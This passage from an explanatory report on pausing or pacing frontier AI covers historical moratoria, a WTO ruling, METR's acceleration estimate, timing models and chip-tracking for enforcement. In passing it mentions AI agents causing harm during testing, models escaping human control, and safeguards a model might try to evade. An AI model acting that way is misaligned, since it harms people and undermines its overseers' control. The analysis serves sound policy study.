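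Part of the confusion comes from the word "pace". Daniel Eth, a safety researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour, at least until somebody can turn it off. Under this definition, AI could keep improving at its present speed. The AI Futures Project defines pacing more broadly as "moderating the time at which" developers build AI above a specified level in a given country or worldwide, which would include a pause.

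The AI Daily Brief complained that signatories with so much influence could have proposed a date or draft criteria for slowing down. That would have made the request much clearer but also forced people with different views to settle on one. Mowshowitz thinks including such details would have been a serious mistake.

About seven weeks later, in September, one signatory did ask for a slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Amodei wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast. He presented the request as a change of mind over the preceding months, though opponents could say it confirmed their reading of the July statement. That statement did not commit him or anyone else to a slowdown, so someone who had supported research into pacing could still reject his plan.

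The lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the companies to work together until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race to build more capable systems. There is no accepted way to compare the two, so the condition could remain unmet for years. An agreement to improve models more slowly until then would be a slowdown of unknown length, and it would become a moratorium if the companies agreed to stop improving them altogether, although the lawmakers asked only for pacing.

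## Earlier cases in which an activity waited for study

Scientists and governments had paused other activities to study their risks before anyone proposed doing so for AI. Biologists stopped some genetic experiments in 1974, the European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, New York put fracking on hold in 2008, and the United States stopped funding certain virus research in 2014. The pauses lasted from a few months to nearly seven years, and New York's ended in a ban.

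### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. They copied the resulting molecules, called recombinant DNA, by putting them into the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. A committee of eleven, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, replied with a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974.

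That letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. For experiments joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the letter asked researchers only to think carefully beforehand. A biologist could tell from these descriptions whether a planned experiment had to wait, whereas an AI developer could not tell from the 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" whether a planned training run had to.

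The moratorium was voluntary, and some of the people who proposed it had to stop their own work. The letter cites experiments by four of its signatories among its examples of the new technique. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," a 1974 letter in *Science*, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The committee would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. The letter also asked scientists to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better or had adequate methods of containment. Under the second condition, research could resume before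 anyone knew how dangerous the molecules were.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratory containment matched the estimated risk. The NIH's 1976 guidelines still prohibited certain experiments.

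### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017 and 2025

Gain-of-function research, as the term is used here, makes a virus deadlier or more contagious to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2012, two groups caused alarm by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers then stopped work on H5N1 for a year (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

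On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals or more contagious through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). Researchers could still test natural viruses, and the head of a funding agency could exempt urgent work on public health or national security. The government encouraged but did not require researchers with existing grants or other funding to stop as well.

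Officials called this a "pause", but the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* calls it a "moratorium". "Moratorium" is more exact because the government imposed the stop.

The study was to compare the benefits of the research with its risks and consider whether safer methods could produce the same knowledge. A federal advisory board would draft recommendations, and the National Academies would hold a conference to discuss them. The government would then adopt a new policy and end the pause. Officials expected the advice to take six months and the policy another three.

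Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called the announcement "really excellent news", but that many researchers were unsure how to proceed. The government did not lift the pause until December 2017, more than three years after it began and much later than officials had predicted. The government had specified what would end the pause and who would decide, which the 2023 open letter on AI did not. But the government's timetable was only an estimate, and funding did not resume automatically when the estimated date passed.

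In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written another policy.

### Hydraulic fracturing in New York, 2008 to 2015

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases natural gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Energy companies wanted to use a high-volume form of it in the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation partly under New York. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation had last reviewed gas drilling in 1992. In its *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015), the department explained that the high-volume method had significant harmful effects that the 1992 review had not studied.

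The department began a new review in 2008 and issued no permits for high-volume fracking until it had finished. Companies could not drill without a permit, so this was a de facto moratorium. The department studied fracking's effects on drinking water, wildlife and local communities, and whether precautions could limit the damage. It published drafts in 2009 and 2011, which drew more than 260,000 public comments, according to the law firm Babst Calland's *New York Issues Final Environmental Review on High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2015).

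In December 2014 New York's health department recommended a ban. The environment department published its final review in May 2015 and formally prohibited high-volume fracking on 29 June, ending what Babst Calland's *New York Formally Bans High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing to Develop Marcellus Shale* describes as a nearly seven-year effort. The department concluded that no practical alternative would adequately limit the harm and "address the scientific uncertainties and risks to public health" (quoted in Batikov, *NY Finalizes Environmental Impact Statement Prohibiting HF*, 2015). Scientific uncertainty had also been a reason to wait when the review began.

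Critics thought this was too little evidence for a total ban. An article in the National Law Review criticized the "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk" and called the final documents a fait accompli, because the state had already announced the ban at a meeting of the governor's cabinet in late 2014. The dates support the second criticism, but they do not show that the whole review was a pretence, because the department had been studying fracking for six years by then.

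New York also had an advantage that a government pausing AI might lack. Companies kept drilling the same shale in neighbouring Pennsylvania, so New York could learn from their wells while most of the local harm stayed there. A government that paused AI could learn from models built abroad, but if one of those models escaped human control, the harm could spread everywhere.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

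In the late 1990s, companies needed approval under EU law to sell new genetically modified crops in the European Union. In June 1999, five member states declared that they would block new approvals until the EU adopted rules for labelling such products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU never formally adopted a moratorium, but applications stalled.

Applications could stall at many stages, as the table of contents of the World Trade Organization panel report *European Communities* (2006) shows. National authorities delayed some applications, and a scientific committee did not complete its review of others. In several cases the European Commission, the EU's executive body, failed to send a draft decision to the committee or council that had to vote on it.

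The EU was waiting partly for better science but mainly for new legislation. The WTO panel found that the moratorium had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003. The WTO set up the panel in August 2003, so the moratorium may have continued after that. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, dates the start of the moratorium to October 1998.

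The new labelling rules allowed approvals to restart, but the moratorium had never been declared, so its end could not be declared either. *WTO decision delayed by complexities of GM issue* (2005), a news report republished by the campaign group GMWatch, said that only two products had been cleared for import by mid-2005. An industry complaint in Bionity's *Changes in biotech regulations must not be an attempt to further delay* later said that the EU had not cleared a new crop for cultivation in ten years.

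### The WTO panel's ruling on "undue delay"

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all grew large amounts of genetically modified crops, took the EU to the WTO in May 2003. They relied on an agreement on rules to protect human, animal and plant health. They argued that the EU had stopped applying its approval law, and did not challenge the law itself. The EU "categorically denied" that there was a moratorium, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

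The panel therefore had to decide when a slow assessment becomes an improper stop. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a paper for the United Nations' trade and development body, explain its reasoning, which ran to 1,087 pages. The main steps were these:

1. The panel asked whether a moratorium existed. It examined what officials had said and intended, the lack of approvals, and the history of each application. It found a general de facto moratorium.
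2. It decided what kind of act this was. The EU had postponed its final decisions without rejecting the applications. The panel therefore treated the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, and did not require the EU to justify it with a risk assessment.
3. It turned to the duty to complete approval procedures "without undue delay", which it understood to forbid an unjustifiable loss of time. The reason for a delay mattered more than its length. Regulators could take as long as they reasonably needed to determine "with adequate confidence" whether a product met their requirements.
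4. It considered whether weaknesses in the existing law could justify the delay, and decided that they could not. Rules that the EU had not yet adopted were not requirements that a product had to meet. If the EU thought similar safeguards were essential, it could have attached them to individual approvals as conditions.
5. It considered whether changing science and the need for caution could justify the delay. It accepted that regulators could be cautious, but only within reasonable limits, because otherwise caution would "swallow the discipline". A lack of evidence did not prevent the EU from reaching a decision, which could have been a refusal.
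6. It looked at the applications one by one and found undue delay for 24 of 27 products. One of the exceptions was a potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years. The complainants had not shown that this delay was unjustified.

The ruling allows a long assessment but not an indefinite refusal to decide. Under the panel's reasoning, an agency that issued safety certificates for AI could spend another year testing a developer's safeguards against a published standard, but it could not delay every application on the grounds that it had not yet written the standard.

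The trade agreement does not cover AI training, so the panel's ruling does not bind anyone who regulates it. Legislators could also avoid the problem of undue delay by openly declaring a moratorium, though under the agreement an open ban would have needed a scientific basis. The agreement lets governments adopt provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, but they must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Several member states had banned products that the EU had already approved, and the panel ruled that these bans did not qualify as provisional measures.

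*Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, objects to the second step. It argues that the EU had in effect banned the sale of all new genetically modified products, and that the panel was wrong to treat this as only a procedural delay. The objection has some force, because a company waiting for approval cannot sell its product whether officials refuse its application or ignore it. But an open refusal at least gives reasons that the company can answer or challenge.

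The panel also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was part of general international law. Roughly, the principle is that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. The panel quoted a 1998 ruling in which the WTO's appeal judges noted that responsible governments commonly act with caution when harm to human health could be irreversible. Advocates of an AI pause make a similar argument about extinction. The risk of irreversible harm may be a good reason to refuse permission, but by the panel's reasoning it would not excuse a regulator from deciding.

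### What can be learned from four cases

| Case | What had to happen first | Length of the wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | 7 months until Asilomar | Research resumed under guidelines |
| Gain-of-function research | A new federal policy | More than 3 years | Funding resumed, then stopped again in 2025 |
| Fracking in New York | A completed environmental review | Nearly 7 years | Ban |
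| Genetically modified crops in the EU | New labelling and tracing rules | At least 4 years | Approvals slowly restarted |

These cases cannot show how often a pause for study succeeds. All four were included because an activity stopped, so they leave out the many proposals that nobody followed, such as the AI letter of 2023. People also disagree about what success means. An opponent of fracking would call New York's ban a success, but a gas company that had waited seven years for a decision would not. Recombinant DNA did not cause the epidemics that some scientists feared, but that could be because the precautions worked or because the danger was small.

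The cases suggest that the way people design a wait affects how it ends. The biologists could resume once they had adequate containment, even if they were still unsure about the hazards. New York's regulators wanted to resolve the uncertainty or find precautions that would deal with it, and concluded that they could do neither. A pause on AI that ended when developers could reliably contain a dangerous model might therefore be shorter than one that required them to understand it. But the four activities differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

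### Maas and Grace on technological restraint

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, looked at a much larger group of cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which challenges the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. By his account, countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

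Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens, partly because abandoned projects are less well known than the weapons that countries built. Historians may also assume that a project ended because it would never have worked, when the real reason was a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between departments.

Cases can also be wrongly counted as restraint. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but batteries were also poor. Projects that ended because they were expensive or impractical are weak evidence about whether governments can stop a technology that works and makes money. In a forum version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, Maas cautions that many of the cases need further analysis and says he does not yet think restraint is warranted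 for AI.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that she believes have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning, fracking and genetically modified food. She concludes that slowing a technology out of caution is common, and that economic pressure to develop it is weaker than people think. One of her examples is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

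The penicillin example is weak evidence about AI, because few people in the 1930s realised what the mould was worth, whereas investors already expect large profits from AI. In another example, Grace writes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. If so, governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but doing so can cause great harm, which supports opponents of a pause.

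### How frontier AI differs

According to Maas, it helped people to abandon a technology when a single institution controlled the work, when the public disliked it, or when developers faced a long and uncertain path with nothing to sell along the way. In 2022 he thought these conditions were weaker or absent for AI. Public dislike may now be stronger, judging by the 2025 poll on superintelligence, but the other conditions still look unfavourable.

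The main difficulty in pausing frontier AI development is that the companies are commercial rivals in at least two competing countries, and no single authority can stop them all. The biologists whose experiments Berg and colleagues wanted to defer belonged to a small academic community that could agree on a moratorium through a letter and a conference. In New York, one state department controlled every permit. The number of AI developers is a lesser difficulty, because far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than could do those biology experiments.

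Much more money is also at stake in AI. In 1974 there was hardly any industry based on recombinant DNA, so scientists mostly gave up time and the chance to be first with a discovery. The American government could halt much gain-of-function research by withholding grants, but AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. Even in the much smaller market for genetically modified crops, three exporting countries fought the EU's moratorium at the WTO, and officials were still in talks about the dispute in February 2008 (WTO, 2008).

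Violations of an AI pause would be easier to detect than violations of earlier pauses in some ways and harder in others. A gas well is hard to hide, and inspectors can test a shipment of maize for altered genes. A biologist could have secretly broken the 1974 moratorium in an ordinary laboratory, but would have had trouble publishing the results. The data centers used for the largest AI training runs are much easier to find than a flask of bacteria. However, nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, and a company can profit from a secret model without publishing anything about it. Unless inspectors could check what the chips were doing, an AI pause would depend on developers' honesty, as the 1974 moratorium depended on biologists' honesty, but developers would have much more to gain by cheating.

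## Whether the time gained would be used well

Biologists used their 1974 moratorium to work out how to contain the bacteria they were altering. A pause on frontier AI would likewise reduce risk only if people learned or built something they would otherwise have lacked when stronger models arrived. Researchers already work on safety while companies train new models, so the benefit of a pause is the extra work they finish before AI reaches a dangerous level. How much they could finish depends partly on when the pause begins, because researchers can learn some things only from strong models.

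### Early and late pauses

In the September 2023 debate, one critic argued that a pause would make safety research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch it fail and correct it. A pause at GPT-4's level would have left researchers testing their ideas on a model that, in the critic's view, developers could already align fairly well. Methods that make models safer also tend to make them more capable, so a ban on capabilities research could also stop safety research.

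The critic's evidence came from the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which are a poor guide to a pause today. Safety researchers then had no general-purpose model to study. They wrote theory and ran toy experiments, most of which the critic considered irrelevant or mistaken. Better methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, came later. In a pause today, researchers would still have every model that companies had already trained.

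Amodei agrees with the critic about 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two would matter. The Hugging Face incident supports him. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what amounted to a shared message board. Nobody could have studied that kind of cooperation in GPT-4.

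Pause advocates answer that people who wait for more informative models may wait too long. Next year's models will always be more informative than this year's, so there will always be this reason to postpone a pause. But a pause has to start before a model can do irreversible harm, and advocates doubt that anyone will recognise when that point has come. A pause also needs laws, inspectors and perhaps treaties, which take years to prepare, so governments that begin only when models look frightening may finish too late.

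Faster development makes a late pause harder to time. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that human delays used to leave a gap between models, when researchers could examine the new model and design better tests. He wants companies to create such gaps deliberately. In August 2026 he did a simple extrapolation from release dates and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted that daily releases would make sense. The extrapolation is a poor forecast, but shrinking gaps do make it riskier to plan on pausing one model before the dangerous one.

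The ideal time to pause is when models are capable enough to show the important faults but too weak to do irreparable damage. Amodei thinks the industry is now in that period.

### What researchers would do with more time

Drake Thomas, one of the Anthropic employees who signed the July letter, listed the work he would like to see if AI development slowed down, and Mowshowitz reproduces the list. Thomas did not say which items need stronger models, so the right-hand column is an inference from the nature of the work.

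| Work on Thomas's list | Does it need stronger models? |
|---|---|
| Much better interpretability, meaning an understanding of what happens inside a model | No, although results may not carry over to later models |
| Independent auditors with money, staff and practice | No |
| Automated alignment research | Partly, since stronger models could do more of it |
| Ways to govern superintelligence | No |
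| A science of how AI behaviour develops | Mostly not, but some behaviour may appear only in stronger models |
| Safeguards that work even if a model tries to evade them | Not to build them, but a full test needs a strong opponent |
| Ambitious alignment projects that use a lot of AI labour | Partly, for the same reason as automated alignment research |
| Detailed investigations of individual incidents | No |
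| Better defences against biological threats | No |

Researchers could begin most of this work with existing models, so a pause starting now would leave them plenty to do. Auditors can train and investigators can study incidents without a pause, but a pause would let them finish more of that work before the next generation of models. Interpretability would probably gain more, because a researcher who now spends a year understanding a model may find that it is obsolete by the end.

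Some safety research needs stronger models than today's, which limits how much a long pause could achieve. If supervision fails in new ways once models surpass human ability, as Irving expects, researchers might spend ten years on today's models and still not know whether their methods would work on stronger ones.

Companies might also spend a pause developing new products or preparing training data for the next run. Even now, outsiders know little about how companies divide their resources. In an autumn 2026 assessment, METR planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A pause meant to gain time for safety research would therefore need rules about how companies use it,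 or at least a way for outsiders to see how they do.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The main purpose of that assessment was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and usually a checkable answer.

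The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate. The second column below gives the results reported in Bot Mutiny. The third column gives each result multiplied by six, which is the progress a complete six-month stop would hold back.

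| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Progress held back by a six-month stop, in months at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times | 11 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 9 to 17 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 7 to 17 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 8 |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

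Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Scores on many of the tests are also close to the maximum, and faster progress on well-specified tasks may not mean equally fast progress on messier ones.

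The released models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that they could fit a steady pace with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they were looking for.

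METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is relevant to whether developers could time a late pause. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic had passed the threshold without recognising it, despite having a written threshold and full access to its own data.

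### What the acceleration means for a delay of fixed length

If AI development doubles in speed, a six-month pause delays about as much progress as companies used to make in a year. Governments still get only six months to act, because legislators, courts and diplomats do not work faster when AI development speeds up. A country's lead also lasts for less time. A rival that is a year behind at the old pace needs only six months to reach the leader's present level if it doubles its speed.

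Safety researchers may be able to do more in six months than they once could. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
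2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers need to get four to nine times as much done.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the new pace might therefore take about ten times as much labour as before.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If safety researchers got a tenfold increase in labour but no extra computing power, the same square-root rule would make their research about 3.2 times as fast. In a six-month pause, they would then do as much research as they would have done in about 19 months at the old speed. This estimate is probably too high, because AI helps most when answers are easy to check, and it is often hard to check whether a model is safe.

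Cotra thinks the acceleration could also compound, and that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Days later it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If progress keeps accelerating, a pause of fixed length will hold back more progress the later it starts, but a government that starts a few months late will also have let more progress happen first.

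### Compute overhang

Time gained during a pause could be lost again if AI then advanced very quickly. The main reason to expect this is compute overhang.

Suppose the largest training run this year uses 100 units of computing power, and without a pause that would quadruple each year, to 400 and then 1,600. Governments impose a two-year ban on runs above 100 units, but companies keep buying chips at the same rate. When the ban ends, a company can go straight from 100 to 1,600 units. Without a pause, researchers would have had a year to find faults in the 400-unit model before anyone trained the 1,600-unit one.

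The jump would be much smaller if companies stopped expanding their data centers and benefited only from better chips. The 2023 critic of a pause used a historical trend in which a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two and a half years. The table compares the two cases.

| Length of pause | Largest run afterwards if spending stays flat and chips improve | Largest run afterwards if companies keep buying chips as before |
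|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 115 units | 200 units |
| 1 year | 132 units | 400 units |
| 2 years | 174 units | 1,600 units |

A jump is plausible because most of the 2023 proposals did not restrict chip research, and manufacturers would keep improving chips for their many other uses. The critic also expected that political fights over how to lift a pause would make a careful, gradual ending unlikely.

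The danger of overhang is that capabilities would rise more suddenly after a pause, not that overhang would by itself take AI beyond the level it would have reached without one. Companies would have at most as many chips as they would have had anyway, and probably worse algorithms.

The overhang would also be smaller if a pause scared investors away, as Leicht expects, because fewer unused chips would build up. An opponent therefore cannot assume both that investment would collapse and that companies would come out of a pause with as many chips as they would have had without one. Regulators could also raise the limit in stages, for example to 200 units and then to 400, but this would work only if they kept to the schedule under commercial pressure.

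Companies would be unlikely to leave their chips idle during a pause. They could run existing models for longer on each problem, which improves the answers, so some of the progress would still arrive gradually. But a company that ended a pause with 16 times the computing power could use it to run far more AI agents that do research, as well as to train a larger model. The combined effect might be sharper than the figures for training runs suggest.

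Nobody has tested any of this, because the industry as a whole has never stopped frontier training. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 was too short and narrow for anyone to measure an overhang. The risk of an overhang is a good reason to specify how a pause would end, but a weak basis for predicting that every pause would make matters worse.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

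Some researchers have modeled mathematically how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive today, whereas his earlier estimate counted those of all future generations.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A safe superintelligence would cure ageing, which would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and raise the average to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching at once gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent, so the high limit comes mostly from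 the assumption about ageing.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (2.5 per cent) and m₁ afterwards (0.07 per cent). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if research removes more risk in that year than people face from dying of other causes.

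The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column follows from the formula and gives the risk level at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Delay if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
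| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

In this model, if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the extinction risk is still almost one in five. Many people would reject that because they also care about future generations. For them, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, and the only aim is for humanity to survive. With the same 10 per cent rate of safety progress and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay rises from 8 months to about 29 years, by which time the risk is just under 1 per cent.

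The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, Bostrom finds that people should launch immediately. If they discount future years of life by 3 per cent annually, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, immediate launch is best again.

### The case for a late pause in Bostrom's model

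Bostrom sides with those who favour a late pause. He expects safety research to advance fastest after developers have built artificial general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, research reduces risk by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and by 25 per cent a year for the next year, removing about 48 per cent of the risk in total. Over the following five years, the rate is 5 per cent a year, and research removes less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

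If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause after building it is about nine months. If developers could build AGI immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also worries that an early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

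This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that developers can hold a finished AGI safely while they study it, since the model includes the risk from AGI itself only at launch. MIRI's researchers would dispute that assumption, and in the Hugging Face incident AI agents caused harm during testing. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. If everyone's death rate doubles then, the nine-month pause shrinks to less than four months. That makes a late pause less useful but does not restore the case for an early one, because the extra danger in the model begins only once AGI exists.

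Bostrom also compares a launch date fixed in advance with a policy that responds to safety tests. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and safety research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, tests shorten the wait and slightly raise the risk at launch. In both, people do better on average by responding to the results. This supports a conditional pause, provided the people in charge act on failed tests.

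### Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and that people today value a year of life at six times their yearly income. If they stop using AI, their income stays at the level it has reached. The best time to stop is when they value a year of life at ten times their yearly income, because the benefit of another year of growth then equals the expected loss of life.

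| Value of each doubling of income | Best time to stop | Income by then | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the previous doubling | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |

In the second case, more income soon adds little to people's lives, but they would still lose just as much by dying. Jones also found that people would accept much more risk if AI reduced deaths from other causes. Bostrom's results depend on the same assumption.

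In Jones's basic model, the yearly risk never falls, so waiting achieves nothing. The model therefore cannot show whether a pause for safety research would be worthwhile, because that requires an estimate of how fast the research reduces the risk. Nobody knows the true rate, so Bostrom tried rates from zero to 99 per cent a year.

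## Whether a pause could be enforced

A pause gives safety researchers more time only if developers stop, including those who could profit from continuing in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the technical work of enforcement into three jobs: making sure known data centers obey the rules, tracking every newly made chip, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets harder as dangerous training needs less hardware.

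### What an enforcer can observe

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors at a small number of plants could still count most new chips and track them to a data center.

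Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, but that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

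Satellites can spot large data centers by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten use 2025 work by Joshua Clymer, who built an automated classifier to do this. It detected every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show exactly at what size detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

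The table compares sites of different sizes, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The last column gives the time each site would need to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, if its chips ran at half their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large buildings, substations and power lines | 3 hours |
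| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Almost nothing | 2 years |

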